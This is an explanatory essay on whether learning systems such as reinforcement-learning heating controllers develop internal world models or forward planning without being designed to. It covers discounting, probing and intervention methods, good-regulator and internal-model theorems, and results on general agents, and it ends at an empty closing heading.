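# Forward-looking behaviour that emerges in learning systems without being designed

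## What it means for a learning system to look ahead

Some machine-learning systems behave as if they took the future into account, although nobody built them to do so. They are trained to keep a quantity steady, score points or guess the next item in a sequence. Their training contains no *explicit directive*, meaning a training term, module or instruction that tells the system to predict later states or to plan. Researchers in control theory, reinforcement learning and the study of neural networks have asked whether such systems still learn to represent what will happen next and what their own actions will cause. Many of these researchers call this ability emergent, although the term is disputed.

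Suppose a heating controller learns by trial and error in a simulated house, and its score depends only on how close one room stays to 20 degrees. Early in training, it turns the heat on when the room falls below 20. After a hundred simulated winters, it turns the heat on at three in the morning, while the room is still at 20, two hours before a frost. What would have to be true inside the controller for this to count as looking ahead?

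Looking ahead may require little of a learning system. Heat takes hours to pass through a floor, so a heating controller that waits for the thermometer to drop scores poorly for hours, and training will favour almost any controller that starts earlier. It could start earlier by using a clock input to heat at three o'clock, or by responding to an outdoor sensor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control* (Rohrer, Frison and colleagues, 2022) notes that most heat pumps in the field follow a "heating curve", a fixed mapping from the present outdoor temperature to a control action. Such a curve can raise the heat before the room has cooled, although it contains no estimate of later conditions.

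*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned controller of this sort in an occupied home in Madrid from 24 March to 5 April 2026. Every half hour, the controller read the indoor temperatures and humidity, the weather outside, and the time and date, then set the heat pump's water temperature and the valves of the underfloor circuits. It had no weather forecast. The researchers used a simulated copy of the house to rank the inputs by their influence on the output, and indoor temperature, humidity, and the time and date ranked highest. A learned daily rhythm would therefore be enough to make the controller start heating early. The controller might also do something more complex with its inputs, but a ranking of inputs can't show whether it does.

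### Four levels

The research literature has no agreed scale for sorting such cases, so the sections that follow use a home-made one.

- *Reaction* corrects a present error. The room is at 19.5 degrees, so the controller adds heat.
- *Anticipation* encodes what is coming. At three o'clock, some quantity inside the controller already tracks the outdoor temperature at five.
- *Consequence modelling* predicts what the system's own action would change. The controller holds an estimate of the room at five if the heat goes on now, and a different estimate if it stays off.
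- *Planning* compares possible action sequences and acts on the best. "Heat gently for two hours, then coast" competes with "wait until half past four, then full power".

Anticipation is easy to confuse with consequence modelling, which is estimating the effects of the system's own actions. A heating controller could encode a coming frost perfectly and still have no estimate of how its valves affect the room, because the weather doesn't depend on the heating.

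*Forward projection*, which covers the upper part of the scale, means using an internal estimate of future states, or of the effects of the system's own actions, to choose the present output. A controller whose internal state tracks the frost is not projecting forward if its output would be the same without that tracking.

### How the training works

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent (here, the controller) takes an action, its environment changes, and it receives a number called the *reward*. In the Madrid system, the reward fell as the heat pump used more electricity and with each degree a room was outside its comfort band. Across 200 simulated heating seasons, the learning algorithm shifted the controller towards actions that led to more reward.

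An agent's *policy* is the rule that turns its observations into actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines it as a mapping from the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. In both of the heating systems above, the policy is computed by a *neural network*, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, adds the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers that the units produce for a particular input are the network's *activations*, and any representation of the temperature at five o'clock would have to be in them. The policy network of Rohrer and colleagues has two internal layers of 64 units, so only 128 activations lie between its input and each heating decision.

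*Model-based* training learns or uses a *world model*, a representation that estimates the next state from the current state and an action. Zhu warns that people also apply the term "world model" to video generators, learned simulators and much else, but only the narrow sense applies here. *Model-free* training adjusts behaviour from reward, with no built-in world model and no search procedure.

*Model predictive control*, a standard method in building engineering, looks ahead by design. At every step, it uses a simplified model of the building to search for the best sequence of heating actions over the next hours or days, then carries out only the first action before searching again. An engineer can point to the part of the program that does the planning.

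The learned controller has no such part, which is the difficulty. "Model-free" describes only how a system is trained and leaves open what it learns. Zhu notes that acting well often requires a policy to capture some of the environment's dynamics implicitly.

### The objective and the mechanism

It would be tempting to settle the matter by looking at what training rewards. Most reinforcement learning maximises more than the next reward. It maximises the *discounted return*,

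$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps from now and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to (but here not including) 1. The weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that earned a reward of 1 at every step forever would thus have the same return as one that earned it, undiscounted, for $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps and then stopped. That number is the *effective horizon*. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) has the same relation the other way round: a horizon of $\tau$ steps corresponds to $\gamma = 1 - 1/\tau$.

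At $\gamma = 0$ the horizon is one step, so the learner's objective counts only the immediate outcome. Such a learner is called *short-sighted*, or *myopic*. At $\gamma = 0.97$ the horizon is about 33 steps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses this value for a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. For a controller that acts every half hour, 33 steps last about 16.5 hours, which is long enough even for a floor that responds slowly.

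Steps beyond the horizon still carry weight. At $\gamma = 0.97$, the first 33 steps carry only about 63% of the total, and the rest is spread over later steps in shrinking amounts. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the effective horizon differently, as the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction $\varepsilon$ of the weight, which is $\log_\gamma \varepsilon$ rounded up. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the same discount factor gives a horizon of 152 steps.

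Changing $\gamma$ can change which behaviour is best, sometimes in an unexpected direction. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a toy example with two branches. The left branch gives an immediate reward of 10. The right branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, so its return is $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$. An agent with $\gamma$ near 0 goes left because it discounts the 50 almost to nothing. The right branch is better when $\gamma$ is between roughly 0.28 and 0.72. Above that range, the −50 cancels so much of the 50 that the left branch is best again. At $\gamma = 0.97$, for example, the right branch's return is about 1.5.

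A training objective can count rewards hours ahead and still produce a controller that only looks up numbers in a table. Tabular Q-learning, a model-free method, is an example. Its table holds an estimate of the return that will follow each action in each situation. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus $\gamma$ times the highest estimate for the next situation. Over many nights, these updates raise the estimate for heating at three o'clock because it leads to a warm room at five. Once training ends, the controller finds the row for "three o'clock, January, room at 20" and takes the action with the highest estimate.

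In a sense, the number in the table is itself a prediction. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* describes its Q-learning agent both as predicting discounted value and as planning over its effective horizon, even though the agent picks actions by comparing stored numbers. This is a borderline case, and where to put it is partly a choice. It is kept off the upper levels here because the number is a single total, from which neither the frost nor the temperature of the room at five can be recovered. If the owner lowers the target to 17 degrees, the old entries are wrong until new experience corrects them, whereas a controller with a model of the room could keep the model and change the target. Loosely speaking, then, a table of this kind belongs with the reactions, because it responds to present readings and any foresight it shows was acquired during training.

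A neural network is harder to classify than a table. Rohrer and colleagues trained two model-free controllers in simulation, with the same algorithm and the same form of reward, for two different houses. In a well-insulated building from 2020, the controller did most of its heating while the outdoor air was relatively warm, when a heat pump runs more efficiently, and let the building store the heat for later. In a leaky building from 1984, where stored heat soon escapes, the controller held the room near 21 degrees, the bottom of the comfort band. Twelve hours of forecast worked best for the efficient house and two for the old one, where longer forecasts made the results worse. The researchers call the strategy for the old house relatively short-sighted. How far ahead a system in effect looks can evidently depend on what its surroundings make worthwhile, as well as on its objective.

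The comparison was model predictive control using the simulator's own equations as its model, which makes it close to the best possible controller. The learned controllers followed very similar strategies and used less than 1% more energy. They needed only one pass through two small layers, whereas model predictive control solves an optimisation problem at every step. Heating records that look almost alike can therefore come from quite different computations.

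(One caution about this experiment: the researchers fed the controllers a perfect forecast of the outdoor temperature. Encoding the coming weather was no achievement here, because it was in the input. The open question is whether any of those 128 numbers stands for what the heating will do to the room.)

### Three conditions for planning

Reinforcement-learning researchers have usually defined planning in terms of an explicit world model that the agent consults before it acts. By that definition a model-free agent can't plan, and the question closes before anyone has looked inside. Bush and colleagues loosen the definition. In their account a plan is a sequence of potential future actions, and an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

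1. It forms plans.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence it when it acts.

This characterisation doesn't depend on how the agent predicts the consequences. The paper calls it pragmatic and argues that it stays close to older ones, since classical AI treats planning as a search for actions that lead to a goal, and neuroscientists speak of selecting actions by how desirable their outcomes are.

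Model predictive control meets all three conditions. The Q-table fails the first because it never represents a sequence of actions. A network that always encoded "heat from three to five" and always did it would fail the second, because it would form a plan of sorts and follow it without evaluating anything. A network that worked out a good schedule in one part while its output depended on another part would fail the third.

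The definition covers only planning at the moment of decision. Bush and colleagues exclude "background planning", in which an agent uses a world model during training to improve a policy that later runs without it. The Madrid controller is a similar case. It learned inside a detailed simulation of the house, but its policy doesn't necessarily contain any part of that simulation.

The second condition is arguably too generous. If any method of prediction counts, a learned rule of thumb such as "late starts end badly" might pass as evaluation. The four-level scale is a little stricter, since planning there requires comparing several sequences, and consequence modelling, the level below, must concern what a particular action would change. Bush and colleagues report evidence for all three conditions in their Sokoban network, so at least one network may meet the definition.

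### Probes and interventions

Checking any of these conditions means looking at activations, usually with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a given fact from them. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer. For the heating controller, one would simulate a few thousand nights, record the activations at three o'clock and note whether frost arrived by five. One would then train the probe to predict the frost from the activations on some of the nights and test it on the rest.

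Suppose the probe is right on 95 of every 100 test nights. That would show that the information is present, but not that the controller uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this gap to the set-up, in which the network and the probe learn separately, for different tasks, and the probe's score doesn't measure what the network was doing.

The score can mislead in a few ways. The most obvious for the controller is that its inputs include the hour, the month and the present outdoor temperature, which together predict frost rather well. A probe could predict frost from those inputs as they pass through the network. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) explains that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina", because a powerful enough decoder could identify objects from the retina's signals even though the retina doesn't recognise objects. A partial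 remedy is to train a second probe on the raw input and credit the network only with how much better the first probe does. Bush and colleagues make this comparison throughout.

The probe may also have learned to compute the fact instead of reading it from the network. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang trained probes on randomly assigned labels, which a probe can match only by memorising. In Belinkov's summary of their results, linear probes tend to do much better on real labels than on random ones, while more complex probes often do well on both. Even when the network has computed the fact, later layers may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes such information as "leftover" from earlier processing.

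So the probe needs a partner. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to the activations, made to test whether they cause the behaviour. In its simplest form, the one that Bush and colleagues use, the experimenter takes the direction $w$ that the probe associates with a fact and adds it to the activations $g$:

$$g' = g + w.$$

On a mild night, one would add the direction for "frost by five" to the network's activations. If the controller then starts the heating at three, and adding a random direction of the same size has no such effect, the network was using that information. One can also erase the direction.

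Experiments on language models show why this second step matters. Belinkov describes work in which Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties from a model's activations. The properties that probes decoded with high accuracy didn't always matter much to the model's performance. Giulianelli and colleagues, however, used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust activations, and the model got better at sentences that test agreement. Models use only some of the information that probes can decode, and a probe's accuracy isn't enough to tell which.

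Interventions have weaknesses too. Pushing too hard drives the activations outside their normal range, and Bush and colleagues found that this lowered their success rate. A negative result is hard to interpret, since the network may encode the fact in a form that a linear probe misses. The experimenter also has to guess in advance which fact to look for. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that it isn't obvious how to extend probing from belief-like states to goals.

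A successful intervention can place a system higher or lower on the scale, depending on which fact is tested. Successfully steering the controller with "frost by five" would show that it anticipates frost and acts on that anticipation. To show consequence modelling, the probe would have to read how warm the room would become under an action the controller may never take, so the experimenter would need to replay the same night in simulation with the heat on and then off. Showing planning also requires evidence about the process, namely that candidate schedules form in the activations and are replaced by better ones before the heat pump does anything.

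## Theory of regulators: when keeping something steady requires a model

If mathematics guaranteed that any controller able to hold a room at 20 degrees has a model of the house, nobody would need to probe the heating controller for one. People often cite a theorem from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, as such a guarantee. The theorem concerns *regulators*, systems that keep some quantity near a target despite disturbances.

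Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed that any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of what it regulates. They thought this was true whether somebody built the model on purpose or it "simply developed as the regulator was improved". They concluded that the living brain must model its environment. If they were right in the ordinary sense of "model", training a system only to keep something steady would be enough to give it a world model.

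### What the theorem proves

In their set-up, a system produces events $S$, such as the positions of aircraft around an airport, and a regulator produces events $R$, such as the actions of the control tower. The two together fix an outcome $Z$. Regulation is successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible, which Conant and Ashby measured by the entropy

$$H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k)\log p(z_k).$$

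Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and it rises as the outcomes become more evenly spread.

If a regulator with the lowest possible outcome entropy responded to the same system event in two ways that led to different outcomes, shifting a little probability towards the response whose outcome is more common overall would lower the entropy further. (Going from a 60–40 split between two outcomes to a 70–30 split lowers it from 0.97 to 0.88 bits.) That is impossible because the entropy is already minimal, so all of an optimal regulator's responses to a particular event must lead to the same outcome. The regulator can therefore always use the same response to that event without raising the entropy. Its response is then a fixed function of the system's event, $R = h(S)$, and that function is the "model" in the title.

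The main problem is that a regulator needs to do very little to count as a model. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball always ends up in the hole, whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest good regulator keeps the putter at an arbitrary fixed angle, say 63 degrees. A constant is a function of the hole's position, so the putter counts as a model of it. At the other extreme, Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator could copy its input to its output and count as a model of a very complex system.

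The proof also assumes that the regulator knows $S$ perfectly. Wentworth shows that without this assumption, the simplest optimal regulator is *equivalent* to one that first estimates the system's state and then acts on the estimate. Two machines can be equivalent in this sense but work differently inside, as the two kinds of heating control in the last section did. The theorem also doesn't cover every good regulator. Conant and Ashby allowed that others might do equally well without being models, though they called these unnecessarily complex, meaning that they contained needless randomness. Thobani doubts that this sense of complexity matches how hard a regulator is to build.

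Another complaint is that low entropy isn't the same as a good result. A commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* imagines a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that fights the garbage succeeds only sometimes, while one that does nothing gets the same filthy streets every day and so has lower entropy. Others replied that "good" here only meant "good at keeping things regular", and that one can choose the outcome variable so that minimising its entropy also maximises whatever one values. That seems a fair defence of the measure, but it doesn't defend the theorem's notion of a model. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* calls the main theorem correct but trivial, which is about right.

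Conant and Ashby also distinguished two kinds of regulator, and this distinction has held up better than the theorem itself. An *error-controlled* regulator corrects a quantity only after it has moved, so some variation always remains. A *cause-controlled* regulator responds to the disturbance itself and can in principle be perfect. Their example is a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. Its blood temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold before the blood has cooled. Acting before the error appears is therefore an advantage, but the cow's reflex could be as simple as a rule that colder skin triggers more heat, like a heat pump's heating curve.

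### The internal model principle

Control theory has a more rigorous relative of the theorem, the *internal model principle*, which Francis and Wonham set out in a 1976 paper of that name. They divide the world into the *plant*, the thing under control (the room and its heater), and the *exosystem*, which the controller can't affect and which generates outside influences such as the weather and the schedule of target temperatures.

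Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, lists the conditions of the classical result:

- The plant is linear, and its equations don't change over time.
- The exosystem is linear as well, and the signals it generates neither die away nor blow up.
- A controller can stabilise the plant, and the measurements reveal enough about its state to do so.
- The error goes to exactly zero in the long run, and the same controller still achieves this if the plant differs slightly from its description.

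Under these conditions, the controller must contain a copy of the exosystem's dynamics.

A steady draught gives a simple example. Suppose it removes one kilowatt of heat from a room, and the controller supplies half a kilowatt for every degree below the target. The room then stays two degrees too cold, because only at that error does the controller supply the full kilowatt. To remove the error, the controller can add an *integrator*, a running total of past errors, to its output. The total grows until the error is gone and then stays at one kilowatt. This total is the controller's copy of the draught, because once the error is zero, both follow the rule "next value equals present value". Against a disturbance that swings like a sine wave, the controller needs an oscillator of the same frequency.

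Such a copy reproduces what the outside world will do next, so it could support anticipation, though not consequence modelling. Ruffini notes that the principle requires no model of the plant beyond what it takes to stabilise it. The principle also applies only when the error must go to zero, which a simple on/off thermostat doesn't require. It has no integrator, and the temperature goes up and down within a band indefinitely, which is good enough for most homes.

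Later versions drop linearity. Thobani examines a very general one, which Wonham published in 2018, with four assumptions:

1. The states of the controller and the plant are functions of the exosystem's state.
2. While regulation is perfect, the sequence of controller states is enough to work out the exosystem's initial state.
3. The whole system ends up in a set of good states and stays there.
4. In the good states, the controller runs by itself, so that its next state depends only on its present one.

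Different exosystem states therefore always correspond to different controller states, so the controller's changes mirror the exosystem's. A reader of *The Internal Model Principle*, an online explanation of these results, objected that this sounds like assuming the conclusion. Its author mostly agreed, but added that the interesting claim is that real controllers meet the assumptions when they work.

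Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* that one can read any internal model of this kind as a set of beliefs about the environment, updated as time passes. An odd consequence of the fourth assumption is that the controller's observations play no real part in the updating, and the beliefs stay correct without them.

Thobani's main counterexample is a bicycle with a suspension spring. The terrain under the front wheel is the exosystem, the frame is the plant, and the spring is the controller. Regulation counts as perfect while the bicycle is level. Each ground height corresponds to its own spring length, so the spring mirrors the terrain, and on level ground its length stays constant. The spring therefore satisfies the definition of an internal model, although it predicts nothing. Thobani concludes that a genuine model must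 make predictions that represent things in the target system, and that the agent must be able to use them to guide its behaviour.

### Repairs

Wentworth's own repair has the regulator store information before it is given its task. Suppose a heating controller gets one set of readings in the evening, can store only a little overnight, and is given one of many possible tasks in the morning, such as warming the bedroom, drying the cellar or spending as little as possible. It has to keep everything from the readings that could bear on any of these tasks, and because storage is limited, it should keep nothing else. Wentworth proves that what it stores must then be equivalent to the Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over the system's state given the evening readings.

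This is a model in a much stronger sense, and the regulator needs it. The conditions are also strong. Decisions must be optimal, information must arrive in at least two rounds, and storage must be as small as possible. The tasks must also be varied enough that any two different posteriors call for different behaviour in at least one task, an idea also used in theorems on goal-pursuing agents. Trained networks meet such conditions only roughly. The stored distribution is a forecast if "the system's state" includes future conditions, such as tomorrow's frost. If the state covers only the present condition of the house, the controller stores information about the house without forecasting anything.

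Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, aim for a result that covers every good regulator. An observer picks a set of good states, each combining a state of the agent with a state of the environment. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty part of that set is closed, meaning that the combined system never leaves it once inside. For each state of the agent, the observer then finds the environment states paired with it in the closed part and calls these the agent's "beliefs".

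A made-up thermostat shows how this works. It has two states, on and off. Each step on warms the room by one degree, and each step off cools it by one. The thermostat switches off when it reads 21 and on when it reads 19. The closed part contains four combinations: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. So an observer may credit the thermostat with believing "19 or 20" while it is on and "20 or 21" while it is off. These beliefs hold together over time. Someone who thought that the room was at 19 or 20 and then heated it by one degree would expect 20 or 21. On reading 21, the thermostat switches to the state that goes with "20 or 21", which is correct though vaguer than it need be. (Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget.)

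They prove that the chosen part of the good set is closed exactly when the attributed beliefs update consistently, so every good regulator has a model in this sense, with no further assumptions. But the beliefs depend partly on the observer. Another observer who chose a different good set or a different closed part would attribute different beliefs to the same device.

The model may also be trivial. A doorstop keeps a door open, so it is a good regulator, and the theorem attributes a model to it. Since the doorstop has only one state, it has a single, unchanging belief, which amounts to "things are fine and will stay fine". Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective who interviews witnesses and rules out suspects, and whose attributed beliefs would change with what the detective finds out. Conant and Ashby took their theorem to show that a designer must begin by building a model, but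 Virgo and colleagues reject that conclusion because of cases like the doorstop. Under Virgo and colleagues' theorem, the question for a trained system becomes how much its model depends on its internal state, rather than whether it has a model. They leave a measure of that dependence to future work.

Ruffini's version measures the model in bits. It treats the world $W$ and the regulator $R$ as computer programs that exchange signals, and takes the complexity $K$ of a string to be the length of the shortest program that prints it. A regulator is good if the record of the world's output is simpler with the regulator on than with it off. The size of the improvement is

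$$\Delta = K(\text{output with regulator off}) - K(\text{output with regulator on}).$$

The regulator contains a model if knowing it shortens the description of the world. The saving, $M = K(W) + K(R) - K(W,R)$, is the information that the two share. Ruffini proves that, once one has seen the simple output $x$, the probability of any particular world and regulator obeys

$$P(W,R \mid x) \le C \cdot 2^{M-\Delta},$$

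where $C$ is a constant and shorter programs are likelier to begin with. If the output became 20 bits simpler, an explanation in which the regulator shares nothing with the world pays a penalty of about a million.

The bound applies to one candidate pair at a time, so Ruffini's inference that low shared information is unlikely overall looks doubtful. A world might print a random string of $N$ bits unless the regulator sends it a single 1, in which case it prints only zeros. The regulator then achieves a $\Delta$ of nearly $N$ bits while containing almost no information about the string. Each such world carries a penalty factor of about $2^{-N}$, but there are $2^N$ possible strings, so together these worlds aren't unlikely. The theorem therefore doesn't seem to rule out a regulator that works like an off switch, much as the other theorems don't rule out the doorstop.

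Because no program can compute $K$, in practice one would use the size of a compressed file instead. A large $\Delta$ would be a reason to look for a model inside the controller, but would not prove that it has one. Ruffini also argues that a good regulator behaves "as if" it had an objective and a planner, but adds that this only describes its behaviour and does not imply that it contains a planning module.

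### A worked example with a delay

None of these results shows when a simple learner would gain anything by predicting. The following example is home-made and small enough to check by hand. A quantity $x$ should be at zero but grows by 20% a step when left alone, and the controller's actions $u$ take effect one step late:

$$x(t+1) = 1.2\,x(t) + u(t-1).$$

At time $t$, the controller reads $x(t)$ and remembers its last action. It can no longer change the next value, because the action that affects it is already on its way. The first value it can still influence is the one after that, $x(t+2) = 1.2\,x(t+1) + u(t)$. To bring this to zero, it has to choose $u(t) = -1.2\,x(t+1)$. Since $x(t+1)$ lies in the future, the controller must work it out from what it has:

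$$u(t) = -1.2\,[1.2\,x(t) + u(t-1)] = -1.44\,x(t) - 1.2\,u(t-1).$$

This rule is $-1.2$ times the predicted next state, and no rule reaches zero sooner. One alternative is the naive reaction $u(t) = -1.2\,x(t)$, which would be perfect if there were no delay. Another is a gentler reaction, $u(t) = -0.36\,x(t)$. Starting from $x = 1$ with no earlier action, the three rules produce these values of $x$:

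| Step | Predictive rule | Naive reaction | Gentle reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.24 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.15 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.67 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.62 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.26 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0 | 2.26 | 0.22 |

The naive reaction fails because it corrects the same error twice. At step 1 it responds to the value 1.2 with a hard push, although its push from step 0 hasn't arrived yet. The swings grow by about 10% a step indefinitely. The predictive rule pushes with $-1.44$ at step 0 and then does nothing at step 1, because it accounts for the earlier push.

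The gentle reaction always applies the same fraction of the present error, and it brings $x$ below 0.1 at step 10 without predicting anything. Any reaction $u(t) = -k\,x(t)$ with $k$ between 0.2 and 1 settles eventually, so stability alone doesn't require prediction. A learner rewarded only for whether $x$ eventually settles would get no more reward by predicting.

The result changes if the score also depends on how large the errors are. Suppose the penalty is the sum of the squared values of $x$. The predictive rule then totals 2.44, all of it from the first two steps, which no controller could have changed. The gentle reaction totals about 5.19, and the best reaction of this form, with $k$ near 0.58, totals about 3.56. Among rules that put one fixed weight on $x(t)$ and another on $u(t-1)$, only the pair $-1.44$ and $-1.2$ reaches 2.44. If a learner can remember its last action, training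 that rewards every improvement therefore pushes it towards these weights, which contain the forecast.

Both the delay and the pressure are needed. Without the delay, the reaction $-1.2\,x(t)$ brings $x$ to zero in one step, and remembering the last action doesn't help. Experiments are needed to show whether training on reward finds such rules in practice, for instance with learners that balance a pole on a moving cart.

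### Do two weights make a model?

If training has arrived at $-1.44$ and $-1.2$, there is a good case that the controller has learned a model. Its two weights are in the ratio 1.2 to 1, the same as the two coefficients in the system's equation. We can recover its forecast of the next state by dividing the output by $-1.2$, which isn't possible with a Q-table. The forecast can also be wrong, as one would expect of a model. If $x$ really grew by 30% a step, the rule would act at step 0 as though the next value were 1.2 when it was going to be 1.3, and $x$ would be 0.25 at step 2 instead of zero.

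The case against is that the controller never has a forecast it could use for anything else. Training has multiplied the prediction and the response together, and the controller can't separate them. If the growth rate changed to 30%, both weights would have to change, to $-1.69$ and $-1.3$, while a controller with a separate model could correct one number and calculate the rest. Thobani's criterion requires a prediction that the agent can use to guide its behaviour, and this controller is at best a doubtful case. Probing wouldn't settle the question, because a linear probe on the raw inputs would already recover the next state perfectly, and there is nothing between input and output to intervene on.

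On the four-level scale, the rule belongs at the very bottom of consequence modelling, if it belongs there at all. It accounts for what its last action is about to do, but doesn't compare that with what a different action would have done. In a larger network, an experiment could address the disagreement. If a single internal unit carried $1.2\,x(t) + u(t-1)$ and passed it on to several outputs, an experimenter could raise that unit by 1 and see whether the action falls by 1.2.

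## Theory of agents and sequence predictors: when good performance implies knowledge of the future

Theorems about regulators guarantee little about a regulator's internal workings, partly because a regulator has a single task. A heating controller that only ever aims for 20 degrees can use a rule that suits 20 degrees. If it could be given any of a thousand tasks, a separate rule for each would be hard to learn, but one description of how the house responds would serve for all of them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) formalise this intuition in *General agents contain world models*, proving that if an agent does well enough on a varied set of multi-step goals, one can work out how its environment behaves from its policy alone.

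### Agents with many goals

The theorem concerns a *controlled Markov process* with a finite set of states, at least two actions, and a probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. These probabilities never change, some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other, and the agent sees the current state in full. A world model here is any estimate of the probabilities with a known limit on its error.

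The simplest goals are to bring about a certain state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals combine these in sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, so "warm the bedroom, then dry the cellar, then switch off" has depth 3.

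The agent need not be optimal. For every goal up to some depth $n$, its chance of success only has to come close to that of the best possible policy:

$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\text{policy } \pi \text{ succeeds}).$$

If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. Apart from this *regret bound*, the theorem assumes only that the agent always takes the same action given the same history and goal, so it applies regardless of the agent's architecture or training.

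### Reading probabilities off choices

Suppose that one step of full heating turns a cool room into a warm one with probability 0.8. To recover this number from the agent, an experimenter can set it an either-or goal:

- press button A now, and then succeed *at most* $k$ times in ten attempts to warm the cool room; or
- press button B now, and then succeed *more than* $k$ times in ten attempts.

The button only marks which alternative the agent has taken. After that, the agent has to return to the cool room and turn on full heating ten times, and it cannot influence how many attempts succeed. Only the first decision matters, so a competent agent has to press the button for the more likely alternative.

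At $k=7$, "more than 7" has a probability of 68%, so the best agent presses B. At $k=8$, "more than 8" has a probability of only 38%, so it presses A. The switch at 8 gives an estimate of 8/10, which is correct. An agent with $\delta=0.5$ could switch only at 8 or 9, so even this mediocre agent would give an estimate of 0.8 or 0.9. The experimenter needs only the agent's first response to each goal, so they never have to run the environment.

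Each attempt adds two sub-goals (get to the cool room and heat it, then see the required result) and the button adds one, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. Call the true probability $p$ and the experimenter's estimate $\hat p$. For an agent that meets the regret bound up to depth $n$, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n-1}}.$$

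With $p=0.8$, $n=101$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most about 0.06. Goal length matters as much as skill, because an agent that reaches only a tenth of the best success rate ($\delta=0.9$) gives about the same precision if its bound holds up to depth 1,001.

The bound is less informative for rare events. If a step of heating bursts a pipe with probability 0.001, the error limit at $n=101$ and $\delta=0.1$ is about 0.005, nearly five times that probability. An agent could therefore meet the bound even if its policy contained nothing useful about burst pipes.

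Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, so the method seems to work in somewhat more cases than the proof covers. However, these agents were model-based, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one, but not whether a model-free agent would acquire one.

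### Agents with only immediate goals

The theorem gives no useful limit at depth 1, so Richens and colleagues prove a separate result for short-sighted agents, whose goals all concern the next state. The policy of such an agent, even an optimal one, puts no limit on any transition probability.

The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every action is then equally good for every immediate goal, so any set of choices is optimal, whatever the probabilities are. The delayed system in the last section is a natural example. Its actions take effect one step late, so a controller scored only on the next value of $x$ could do anything without losing reward.

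The result shows only that a short-sighted agent *need not* learn a world model, and some might learn one anyway. Such an agent's choices can also reveal how actions rank by their immediate effect, though not how large the effect is. For example, if an optimal short-sighted controller turns the heat on when asked for a warm room, then heating is at least as likely as not heating to make the room warm at the next step.

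Most learned controllers are neither short-sighted nor general, so neither theorem applies to them. The heating controller in Madrid, for example, counts rewards many steps ahead but pursues a single fixed objective, so we can't tell from either theorem whether it has a model of the house.

### Random choices and hidden states

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) drops two of the assumptions: that the agent never randomises and that it sees the whole state.

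An agent that can randomise could, at $\delta=0.5$, toss a coin between buttons A and B for every $k$ and still meet the regret bound, and the experimenter would learn nothing from its choices. Below 0.5, the agent has to favour the likelier alternative whenever the two differ enough in probability, so the experimenter can still find the switch, but less precisely. For 50 attempts with $p=0.8$ and $\delta=0.1$, allowing randomisation raises the error limit from about 0.06 to about 0.10.

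The extension to hidden states is correct as stated, but it covers a strange kind of competence. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so an agent that can't tell where it is can still have a policy that encodes the environment. Cifuentes points out that the goals still refer to the true states and have no deadline. After pressing a button, the agent can move at random and will eventually make all its attempts without noticing. Everything the experimenter recovers comes from the first choice. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent might not need the transition probabilities at all. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

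### Is the model in use?

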